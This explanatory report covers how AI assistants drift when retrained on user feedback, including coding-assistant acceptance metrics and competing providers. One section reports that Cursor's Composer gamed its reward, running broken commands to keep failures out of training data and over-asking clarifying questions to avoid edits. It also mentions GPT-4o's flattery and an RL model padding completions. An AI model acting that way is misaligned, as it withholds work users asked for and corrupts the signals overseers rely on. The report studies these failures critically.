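In each of the three loops below, style A starts at 60 percent of answers. In the first loop, users keep both styles equally often, and half of every training set is a fixed sample split evenly between them. The second loop has the same fixed sample, but users keep style A 1.2 times as often as the other style. The third has the same user preference but no fixed sample.

| Round | Fades | Settles | Runs away |
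|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 57.1% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 55.8% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 54.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 54.5% | 90.3% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 54.5% | 98.3% |

The loop that fades has a gain of 0.5. The one that settles has about the same gain, but users' steady preference for A brings A's share to about 4.5 points above an even split, whatever share it started with.

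The runaway curve is the easiest to misread. If A starts at 10 percent, it gains 1.8 points in the first round, about 4.5 points a round near the middle, and less than one point a round above 95 percent. An auditor who sees only the early rounds may think nothing is happening, and one who sees only the late rounds may think the loop has settled at a healthy level.

Estimating the gain from successive changes can also mislead. In Hardt's linear setup, each round's change equals the previous change multiplied by the gain. The first two changes in the last column of the table are 4.3 and 4.1 points, so their ratio would put the gain just below 1. But the changes are shrinking only because a share can't go above 100 percent. Plotting the logarithm of the odds avoids this problem. On that scale, the runaway loop climbs in a straight line, by 0.18 a round, while the settling one levels off.

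Kongsilp's self-judged runs rose and then fell, which none of these curves do. If a single quantity determines its own next value and the gain is positive, it can only keep moving in one direction. A rise followed by a fall means something else is also changing, such as the quality of the lessons, so a team should plot the quality of the model's training material alongside its performance. The team should also keep watching after the curve looks flat. Kongsilp had planned to stop the runs with the stricter judge after 14 days, when four of the five were still close to the true-outcome runs, and saw them decline only because the experiment continued to day 60.

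## Training coding assistants on accepted and rejected suggestions

Much of the evidence on repeated retraining comes from simulated users, but coding assistants provide evidence from real ones. Programmers effectively grade each suggestion within seconds by accepting or ignoring it, and a company can collect millions of these grades a day. The usual summary is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. A model can raise this rate by suggesting better code, but also by suggesting less or sticking to code that is easy to guess.

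### Cursor's two-hour loop

Cursor's editor includes Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next change after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the editor displays the prediction, the programmer can accept it with the Tab key or keep typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step, so twenty retraining rounds can take less than two days.

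Cursor releases new versions quickly because it uses a form of reinforcement learning that requires on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the model that is being trained. After each update, the existing data comes from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect more data before it can update the model again.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

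0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25 percent, so a model that maximizes the reward will show a suggestion only above that threshold. Rewards of 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection would raise the threshold to 40 percent. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on a suggestion's size.

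### Fewer suggestions, higher acceptance

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both figures are relative changes and the two models received comparable requests, programmers accepted about 1 percent more suggestions than before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, while the new one shows 790 and they accept 303. Rejections fall from 700 to 487, which helps programmers because unwanted suggestions are distracting. But the total under the illustrative reward more than doubles, from 50 to 106, although programmers accept only three more suggestions. A rising reward curve is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more capable.

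GitHub published similar figures for three 2025 releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature much like Tab. The last column of the table below shows the product of the two changes, under the same assumptions.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
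| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but by far the largest rise in the number of accepted suggestions. GitHub deliberately made the May model make fewer suggestions because some developers had complained about getting too many, though others wanted more.

### No evidence from suggestions never shown

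When Tab shows nothing, the reward is zero whether or not the programmer would have welcomed a suggestion. This makes underestimates of how often programmers will accept a certain kind of suggestion much harder to correct than overestimates. If Tab overestimates, it keeps showing that kind of suggestion, and the rejections correct the estimate. If it underestimates, it stops showing that kind and gets no more data about it, which creates survivorship bias among suggestions instead of users.

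If programmers would accept 30 percent of suggestions involving some obscure library, and Tab has shown 100 of them, there is about an 11 percent chance that programmers happened to accept fewer than 25, which would put these suggestions below the 25 percent threshold. Cursor has so much data on common code that this kind of luck doesn't matter there, and a model can also generalize from similar code. The risk is greater for rare kinds of work and for tasks the model used to do badly. If a later version gets better at something its predecessor had stopped suggesting, the log contains no acceptances that would show the improvement.

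### Earlier display filters

Before Cursor trained a model to withhold suggestions, other companies used separate filters. In 2022 Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered Copilot's editor extension, and his *copilot internals* describes a small formula that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and the last character before the cursor. If the score was below 15 percent, the extension didn't request a suggestion. One feature was whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, so that choice could affect whether another appeared. GitHub hasn't said what it trained the score to predict, but Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess that it was whether the programmer would accept the suggestion.

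A better filter would estimate whether a suggestion saves time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, showed that, under simple assumptions, a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above:

(reading time + waiting time) ÷ (writing time − editing time)

A long suggestion might take 4 seconds to read and, if accepted, replace 60 seconds of writing with 20 seconds of editing. Ignoring waiting time, it is worth showing if its chance of being accepted is above 10 percent. A short suggestion that takes 1 second to read and saves 2 seconds of typing is worth showing only if that chance is above 50 percent. A fixed threshold of 25 percent would hide some useful long suggestions and show some short ones that waste time.

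These times are hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model of reading time explained only 13 percent of the variation, so they used the chance of acceptance alone. They tested their filter on Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft. The programmers had already reacted to every suggestion in the test, so the researchers could check what the filter would have discarded.

One setting hid 52.9 percent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3 percent of those. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, it would hide 529, including 46 of the 225 that programmers had accepted. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5 to 38 percent (179 of the remaining 471), while the number of accepted suggestions would fall by a fifth. Mozannar and colleagues estimated the new rate at 45.6 percent but expected that to be an overestimate. Another setting hid a quarter of the suggestions and lost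 only about 6 percent of the accepted ones.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a live test at JetBrains, another maker of code editors. Filters raised acceptance rates by 33 to 48 percent, depending on the programming language, while the share of all code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 percent. None of these falls was statistically significant, with only 157 to 278 users per language, but they agreed with the team's offline tests.

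To train a new filter, JetBrains has to switch off the old one, which would otherwise determine which suggestions users see and react to. Switching it off makes the product noticeably worse, so the company has only a small dataset for training filters.

A second JetBrains model decides whether to request a suggestion. It blocked about 20 percent of requests, yet suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8 percent. de Moor and colleagues attribute the gap to users changing how they worked with completions, which created new opportunities for suggestions. Replaying an old log would not have shown this change, because the logged requests are fixed.

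### Composer's two ways of avoiding failure

Cursor now trains Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that each round starts with billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from real use. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests it before release. Most users react within an hour of an edit, so their reactions arrive in time for Cursor's five-hour cycle.

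In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error and did not say how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. The shorter wait may explain part of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

On two occasions, the training taught Composer to avoid tasks instead of doing them better. In the first case, it used broken commands to keep likely failures out of the training data. In the second, it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began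 to drop steeply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward, but it has not published the new formula.

Composer has the same incentive as Tab. With Tab's illustrative numbers, Composer scores better by asking a question than by making an edit whenever the edit has less than a 25 percent chance of success. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in such cases, but a user who gives Composer a hard task usually wants it to try.

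Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live training than in simulations, because real users want their work done, and that each trick shows developers a flaw to fix. This argument is convincing for tricks that annoy users or show up on a chart, as the fall in edits did. It is less reassuring about behavior that users like but serves them badly, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which earns good ratings and few complaints.

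### Why acceptance favors short suggestions

Suppose each line of a ten-line suggestion independently has a 95 percent chance of being right. All ten lines will be right only about 60 percent of the time, so a model can raise its acceptance rate by offering one line at a time.

In an offline experiment, Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion, then had it choose how much to display of correct solutions to 164 programming problems. Once the prompt contained some of the solution's code, the model's top choice was at most a fifth of the full solution for more than 60 problems, and a single token for at least 40. Part of this bias toward short suggestions may come from the training data, since Copilot's own suggestions may have been short.

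GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It added other targets, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. Its next custom model raised that number by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent. But counting characters can reward padding, and an early version trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions with too many comments. GitHub had to penalize unnecessary comments.

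GitHub uses feedback less directly than Cursor does. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes a newer model that learns from an AI grader's verdicts. Over 24 rounds, the teams revised the grader's instructions to make its verdicts better match users' decisions to accept or dismiss suggestions. Users' reactions to earlier models therefore still influence the new one, but the grader can also apply standards that users' clicks don't capture.

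The training data also depends on which users it comes from. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026, it would train on individual subscribers' interactions unless they opt out. It excludes business and enterprise customers, so the data will under-represent the kinds of code those customers write.

### Learning from the finished code

A model can learn from the code a programmer ends up writing instead of from the decision to accept or reject a suggestion. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. For each request, the system records the code before and after the cursor and tracks what fills the gap. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes the contents of the gap as the right answer. Another AI model then cuts this answer down to a single logical step, and a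 further check removes faulty examples.

This method covers part of the blind spot, because programmers complete the code whether or not the assistant has shown them a suggestion. But the deployed model still influences the data, because when a programmer accepts a suggestion and leaves it unchanged, the old model's output becomes the "right answer". Dong and colleagues also warn that the finished code may be a quick hack that the programmer settled for.

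Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own programmers rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among outside users, the rate was 25.0 percent with the conventionally trained model and 37.6 percent with the new one. The share of code that the model wrote grew much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent inside the company and from 36.1 to 40.6 percent outside it. Without knowing how many suggestions users saw, it is hard to tell how much of the higher acceptance rate came from showing fewer suggestions.

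Dong and colleagues found that the model easily learned to withhold suggestions, and did so too often when too many training examples had an empty gap. With 50,000 examples, the best mix was one empty gap for every ten filled ones. They kept the main training set at that size while refining the pipeline, so the results show that this kind of data is useful, but not what happens when a company repeats the cycle of deployment and retraining many times.

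### Acceptance depends on the programmer

Different programmers can react differently to the same suggestion, as can one programmer at different times. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) compared accepted and rejected suggestions in usage logs and found that accepted ones tended to involve developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. This could reflect habit, easier work, or a better match between the model and the project.

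What the programmer is doing at the time may matter even more. Mozannar and colleagues describe an experiment in which 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each suggestion, such as checking it or thinking about something else. A model that predicted acceptance was right 62 percent of the time using the logs alone and 84 percent when it also had the labels. Ordinary logs don't contain those labels, so a company that trains on rejections will sometimes penalize good code that a programmer rejected because they were busy.

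Because of these differences, the acceptance rate also depends on who uses the feature. If programmers who rarely accept suggestions get annoyed and switch it off, the rate rises even if the remaining users accept suggestions no more often than before.

The interface also affects acceptance. The Microsoft teams kept the model fixed and stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, which cut dismissals by 22 percent. In another test, they switched off a feature that displays a suggestion piece by piece as it arrives. Users accepted 10 percent fewer suggestions, but the amount of code they kept did not change detectably. A company that trains on such reactions should record which version of the editor each user had, or it may mistake an effect of the display for an effect of the model.

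### How much accepted code survives

Programmers often accept code to try it out and then delete it. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) followed 452 accepted completions and found that 13.7 percent were intact in the final program, while programmers had discarded 62.2 percent. It also cites a study of about 53,600 editing histories, in which programmers removed the completion in 31 percent of cases. The samples and the definitions of removal differ, so neither figure is a general rate. But both are too high for a company to treat acceptance as proof that a suggestion was useful.

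*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analyzed 53,600 developer edits and found that people mostly either keep a completion nearly whole or remove it entirely. Most edits happen within 15 minutes of acceptance. Checking whether the code is still there after 15 minutes would therefore capture much of what happens to it. Thakkar found that Copilot's extension made similar checks at five points between 15 seconds and 10 minutes. It counted a suggestion as "still in code" if fewer than about half of its words had changed, a generous standard.

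Measuring how much accepted text users keep can reveal problems that counting acceptances does not. When the Microsoft teams tested their new model on live users without changing the editor, users accepted 2.9 percent more suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. But 13 percent fewer accepted characters remained after 30 seconds, and 12 percent fewer after five minutes. After the teams also changed how the editor displayed suggestions, a second test found no significant loss.

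Even retention is only a rough guide to correctness. An earlier version of the same model passed its live test with no significant decline on any main measure, but staff who used it then noticed that it sometimes put correct code a line or more away from where it belonged. Across the teams' live tests, users did not reliably keep more code from versions that solved more multi-line programming problems.

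The link to productivity is weaker still. de Moor and colleagues cite research in which acceptance rates correlated strongly with how productive programmers felt. They also cite Becker and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced programmers using early-2025 tools thought they were about 20 percent faster when they were about 20 percent slower. Current tools are much more capable, so that finding may be out of date, but a programmer's sense of speed is still a poor substitute for measuring it.

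Programmers may also misjudge how much they clean up their code. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), monthly deletions grew by about 102 each month among people who used AI tools, compared with about 8 among people who did not. Yet half of the participants in a survey thought that AI had not changed how often they edited their code. However, AI users may have deleted more simply because they wrote more code.

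### Four counts to read together

No single measure covers all of this, so a company should follow suggestions from display to later repair. Suppose it randomly assigns equal numbers of users to two versions of an assistant:

| Suggestions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Still in the code after 15 minutes | 200 | 180 |
| Of those, repaired within a month | 20 | 27 |

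The acceptance rate has risen from 30 to 38 percent, but the number of suggestions that lasted without repair has fallen by 15 percent, from 180 to 153. The new version interrupts people less but also leaves them with less working code. Whether it is better overall depends on how disruptive the interruptions were, but the acceptance rate alone would not have shown the drop in working code. The company should also count characters, because one long suggestion can replace several short ones.

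Repairs are the hardest of the four to count, because programmers also change good code when a project's needs change. The fairest comparison is with human code in the same project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked about 649,000 lines from 215 open-source projects and found that people did not modify code from AI agents sooner than human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that this result can depend on how researchers track and weight the lines. In one project, later changes affected 17 percent of the lines written with supervised AI tools and 93 percent of the human lines. In another, they affected 73 percent of the AI-assisted lines and 1 percent of the human lines.

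A month is also too long to wait in a loop that produces a new model every few hours, so training has to rely on faster signals, such as acceptance or the first hour of retention. The company can still use repairs to check, every month or so, whether versions that score well on those signals also produce code that lasts.

The four counts exclude suggestions that the assistant withheld. The company could generate some of these without displaying them and compare them with what the programmer wrote next, much as Echo does with its training data. This comparison would miss suggestions that differ from the programmer's code but would have worked just as well. Displaying a small random share of the withheld suggestions would measure their acceptance directly, but it would interrupt programmers more often.

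## Allowing for users who choose among competing assistants

A user unhappy with an assistant can move to a competitor, whose next model then learns from that person's reactions. If different kinds of people settle with different companies, each model trains on a different audience, and models that started out alike can diverge. Theorems, laboratory experiments and simulations show how this could happen. Evidence from the real market covers only how people choose and switch assistants.

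### How users divide among providers

In the earlier example, 60 percent of users wanted short answers (0) and 40 percent wanted long ones (1). A single assistant started at 0.4, with an average squared error of 0.24, and gradually drove away the users who wanted long answers. Now suppose two companies compete, with assistants that start at 0.35 and 0.45. The first is slightly better for users who want short answers, and the second is slightly better for those who want long ones. If all users choose the assistant that suits them better and each company retrains on data from its own users, the assistants move to 0 and 1, and all users get the answer length they want.

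Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, proved that markets in which users choose among competing providers tend towards a division where providers specialise in different groups of users. In their setup, each group shifts towards the providers that serve it with less error, and each provider adjusts its model to reduce the error on its current users. They assume that neither users nor providers plan ahead and that each group's needs stay fixed.

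An outcome is asymptotically stable if the market returns to it after any small disturbance. In every such outcome, each group uses a single provider. A group that splits between two equally good providers won't stay split, because a slight improvement at one attracts more of the group, whose data then makes that provider's model even better for the group.

Dean and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the division with the lowest total error is stable. Competition can therefore avoid the loss of badly served groups that Hashimoto and colleagues found with one provider. But a worse division can also be stable. Suppose two providers serve three groups of equal size that want answers at 0, 0.4 and 1. If the first two groups share a provider, it settles at 0.2, the other settles at 1, and the average squared error is 0.027. If the last two groups share a provider, it settles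 at 0.7, the other settles at 0, and the error is 0.06. The middle group still has no reason to switch, because 0.7 is closer to 0.4 than 0 is. Which division emerges depends on where the providers started.

The groups in this theory can also be kinds of task. Dean and colleagues give the example of two language models, one good at creative work and the other at homework questions. Each may receive more and more of the prompts it already handles well, even if the same people use both.

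### The overspecialization trap

Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a similar market. In their model, every user has a favorite provider, out of habit or loyalty, and chooses it with probability τ. Otherwise, the user chooses whichever provider has the smallest error for that user.

They proved that for any τ of at least one half, there are markets in which some provider ends up with a model that does arbitrarily badly on the population as a whole, even though some model would serve everyone well. In the market they constructed for the proof, this provider makes no errors on its own users. Its model serves other people badly, so they don't choose it, and it never gets the data it would need to improve for them. The theorem doesn't establish how common such markets are.

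The two papers disagree mainly because they measure different things. For the two assistants at 0 and 1, Dean and colleagues measure the error people get from the assistant they actually use, which is zero. Narang and colleagues measure the error each assistant would have if everyone used it, which is 0.4 for the assistant at 0 and 0.6 for the assistant at 1. Both are worse than the 0.24 of the single compromise assistant.

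The earlier paper assumes that users always move towards better service, while in the later one, loyal users may stay with a provider that serves them worse. In the market constructed for the proof, though, loyalty doesn't harm users in the end, because each person's favorite provider becomes the one that serves them best.

Which measure matters more depends on how easily people can switch assistants. Specialized assistants suit someone who switches freely, but they are a problem for an employee whose firm pays for only one, a user whose needs change, or a company that hopes to win over its rivals' customers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that no single language model dominates across all uses, yet most firms concentrate their use on one. For those firms, a model's performance outside its specialty matters a good deal.

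### Learning from rivals' answers

Narang and colleagues propose that a provider in this trap collect prompts typical of the whole population, send them to its rivals' models, and train on the answers alongside its own users' data. They call this *probing*. When the provider sends a prompt to several rivals, it uses the median of their answers, so a few bad answers have little effect.

Probing helps only if the rivals' answers are good. Narang and colleagues proved limits on the resulting error for several situations, such as when most rivals do well on the whole population, or when the provider knows of one market leader that does. Probing can work even if every rival is overspecialized, as long as the provider knows which rival each kind of user prefers. The provider can then query each rival only about the users who prefer it, for whom its answers are best.

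They tested this with five simulated providers that predicted whether people in the Alabama census data had jobs. Probing raised one provider's accuracy on the whole population from about 60 percent to 78 percent, about one point below a model trained on everyone. In a related test, 50 answers from rivals were enough to reach about 78 percent accuracy on a population of 38,221. But the researchers created the users' loyalties by grouping similar people, and most of their models were linear. Each employment prediction also has a single right answer, unlike most requests to an assistant.

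Probing a rival assistant would show what it tells its users, but not whether they liked the answers. The answers would also reflect what the rival's model had learned from its users. Narang and colleagues studied a provider that collects answers once, at the start. They warn that if providers kept learning from each other as they all changed, the process could become unstable in ways that resemble model collapse.

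### Training copies of a model on partisan feedback

Real assistants would drift apart only if people chose among them according to taste, each audience's feedback changed its model, and users noticed the change and responded to it. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) examined this process in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They used political opinions, where groups of users can want different answers to the same question.

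Their evidence on choice comes from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use while being paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later, paid one.

Overall, 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected if they chose among four at random. Some participants saw the systems' real names and others saw neutral labels. Estimates from Törnberg and colleagues imply return rates of about 77 percent with names and 65 percent without, so brand recognition explains only part of this tendency. Returning to a model also doesn't prove loyalty, since people may have liked the same answers twice.

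To test the effect of feedback, the team trained pairs of identical models on the reactions of simulated users. For each of 500 survey questions, a model wrote eight answers, and 50 simulated users each preferred the answer most popular in their party and rejected the least popular. One model in each pair learned from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The team then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly.

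| Model | New questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |

These are averages over five runs for each model. In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Chance differences in training could not easily produce the same direction every time, but they could account for some of the disagreement in the table. The team did not train pairs of copies on the same kind of audience, so we can't tell how much.

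Disagreement between the copies depended heavily on the strength of the training. With a gentler setting, the Qwen copies disagreed on only 3.1 percent of the questions and the Mistral copies on 3.8 percent. Disagreement also depended on the amount of feedback. In a separate experiment with a smaller Qwen model, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased disagreement from 20.6 to 32.9 percent, although the questions and the users' opinions stayed the same.

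Some of the drift spread to subjects the models had received no feedback on. When the team left a whole area, such as foreign policy, out of the feedback, the larger Qwen copies still disagreed on 34 to 40 percent of questions about it, depending on the wording of the prompt, and the differences still followed party lines. With Mistral, the drift spread reliably mainly to economic policy and welfare. A company that checks only the topics its users rate most often could therefore miss some of the change.

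### How pooled feedback changes the result

The team then replaced part of each audience's feedback with pooled feedback from the whole survey population. They used the small Qwen model and ran each condition once. The middle column below shows how much the two feedback streams still differed in their share of Democrats.

| Feedback from the shared pool | Difference in Democratic share | Questions answered differently |
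|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 points | 3.8% |

Disagreement fell roughly in proportion to the difference between the audiences. When both copies learned from random samples of the same population, 3.8 percent disagreement remained, which is roughly how much chance produces in this model.

The 90/10 split is extreme, but the table also covers a milder one. With only two assistants and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 20-point gap between the parties' choices would give each assistant a 60/40 audience. That gap is about the size of the larger of the two in the companion experiment. The audiences' Democratic shares would differ by 20 points, as in the row with 75 percent pooling, where the copies disagreed on 10.0 percent of the most partisan questions. This is more disagreement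 than chance seems to produce, but less than a third of the disagreement with fully separate feedback.

A company doesn't necessarily need its rivals' logs to pool feedback in this sense. The shared feedback in the experiment came from a survey of the public, and a representative panel of raters could serve the same purpose. Someone would still have to decide which groups to include and how to combine conflicting opinions, and Törnberg and colleagues point out that this is a political choice.

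Pooling also doesn't guarantee that everyone gets the same answers. In another experiment, the team trained single models on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24 percent of new questions, while Qwen did so for 3 to 4 percent. These figures come from one run per model. A shared assistant that can infer a user's party may reproduce the split among its own users, and comparing different companies' models would not reveal it.

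### Simulating repeated choice and retraining

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated what happens when choice and training influence each other repeatedly. They placed 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 to 1. The users formed two clusters, around −0.4 and 0.4, and the models started near the center with small random differences. In each of 100 rounds, users were more likely to choose a model close to their own position, and each model then moved according to this rule:

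next position = position + 0.05 × (audience average − position) − 0.01 × position

The second term pulls a model towards its audience, and the last term pulls it back towards the center. With the main settings, small initial differences grew as the models attracted different audiences and learned from them. The correlation between the models' initial and final positions was 0.974, so a model that started slightly to the left usually ended up further left.

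In a control condition, users chose models as before, but the researchers shuffled the feedback at random among all users before each model learned from it. This removed most of the differences between models, even though users' choices and the total feedback were unchanged. Giving every model the same pooled feedback had a similar effect. Sorting alone was therefore not enough to make the models diverge, because each model also had to learn from its own users.

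Whether small differences between the models grow depends largely on the users' sensitivity, meaning how strongly a model's closeness to their own position affects their choice. The main simulation set this at 4. At that setting, while the models are still close together, a model's audience is on average about 1.65 times as far from the center as the model is. A model at 0.100 attracts an audience that averages about 0.165, and the rule moves the model to about 0.102. The loop gain is about 1.02 per round, so small differences double in roughly 31 rounds. If the sensitivity is 2, the same model's audience averages only about 0.08, the model moves back to 0.098, and the differences die out.

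Both sensitivities are consistent with the 19.9-point gap in the companion experiment, because the experiment measured which models people chose but not how different those models seemed to them. The gap implies a sensitivity of about 4 if the models seemed very similar, and about 2 if they seemed twice as far apart. The smaller gap from the first task implies a sensitivity between 1 and 2, which is too low for growth in this calculation. A tendency to return to the same model, which the main simulation leaves out, strengthens the drift and can turn a borderline case into a growing one.

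The simulation therefore can't show whether real assistants will drift apart politically, and Törnberg and colleagues don't claim it can. The feedback in their training experiments was synthetic and treated all members of a party alike. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, and companies train their assistants differently from how the team trained these models. No one tested whether users respond to the differences the training produced. The companion experiment used existing commercial systems, which differ in many other ways. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between the trained copies without knowing which is which.

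### How people choose in the real market

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of actual switching. It uses card payments by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of them paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Only 20 to 45 percent of customers, depending on the provider, were still subscribing after a year.

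Switching also rose around major releases. Kitson (2026) found in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the share of people who had paid only for the rival the month before and now paid the releasing company rose by around 25 percent. That figure is the relative increase in switching, not the share of the rival's customers who left.

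Audiences can stay split between assistants even when retention is low. In the main simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, users had no loyalty and chose afresh every round, yet the models still diverged. The people who leave an assistant can be replaced by others with the same tastes, so a lasting split depends on whether each company keeps attracting a different kind of user.

The payment data give more reason for doubt on that question. Egan and colleagues estimate that consumers differ a lot in how much they value AI services in general, but much less in which provider they prefer. They also find that people increasingly treat the services as substitutes. If most people want the best model at a good price, a small difference in political tone or style will not change many people's choice. However, Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that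 card records show only that someone paid, not why they chose a service. The study also can't show whether the people who switched had different opinions from those who stayed.

The data exclude free users, who can rate answers too. They also exclude business accounts, but this matters less here because, as Egan and colleagues point out, AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data.

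Turnover is also lower among established customers, who may supply much of the feedback at any given time. YipitData, a company that analyzes purchase receipts, found that 80.4 percent of people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025 were still active ChatGPT subscribers six months later. Kitson puts six-month retention among OpenAI's new customers at 55 percent. The samples differ, but a gap in this direction is to be expected because many new customers are only trying the service, while many of the subscribers on any one date have already stayed for a long time.

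People who use two assistants give feedback to both, which makes the two audiences more alike. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services is common but has declined. In YipitData's sample, 2,439 people paid for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 24.7 percent had kept only Claude and 5.0 percent only ChatGPT. As more people settle on one service, this natural pooling of feedback weakens.

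The evidence that people choose assistants by task is clearer. A June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent and Gemini for 25 percent. Claude had an overall share of only 7 percent but received a third of coding tasks. This fits the example of creative work and homework in Dean and colleagues' paper.

Users who choose an assistant by task affect training differently from users who choose by taste. If one company receives more coding questions and another more requests for recipes, each will have less data on some subjects. But Hardt's theorem implies that a flexible enough model can still learn the right answer to every kind of question, as long as every kind keeps appearing. If one company's users like long, warm answers and another's like short, dry ones, the companies will get different feedback on answers to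 the same questions, and their models will learn to answer those questions differently.

Users do seem to vary in their tastes in style. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, analyzed randomized comparisons from LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Users differed mainly in their preferences for features such as length, tone, formatting and ease of reading, and models differ systematically on these. Because style also affects almost every answer, it may be a more likely basis for drift than politics. None of these studies tested whether people choose their regular assistant by style, or whether the assistants' styles have moved apart as a result.

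### What a provider can detect from its own data

A company whose assistant suits only part of the public may see excellent results in its log, like the specialized provider in Narang and colleagues' constructed market. The log could look the same as that of a company that serves everyone well, and no amount of testing on the company's own users would reveal the problem.

Correcting for the mix of users helps only a little, because the members of a group who chose an assistant are not typical of that group. Suppose half the public prefers brief answers and half prefers detailed ones. A company offers a terse assistant, and 80 percent of its users prefer brief answers. Among all people who prefer brief answers, 85 percent approve of the assistant's answers, whether or not they use it. Among people who prefer detailed answers, 75 percent of the assistant's users approve, but only 60 percent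 of the whole group would.

| How the company estimates approval | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over its own users | 83% |
| Own users, reweighted to match the public | 80% |
| Random sample of the public | 72.5% |

Reweighting removes only 3 of the 10.5 points of error. The rest comes from detail-leaning people who never signed up or have already left, and only people outside the company's audience can supply the missing information. The June 2026 survey suggests that such gaps exist for real assistants. Users and non-users of an assistant differed in how trustworthy they considered its provider, and the difference was by far the largest for Claude.

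The company can still check its own data for a jump in departures when a competitor releases a model, and it could ask new users at signup which assistant they used before. Neither method shows how the people who left are now influencing a rival's model.

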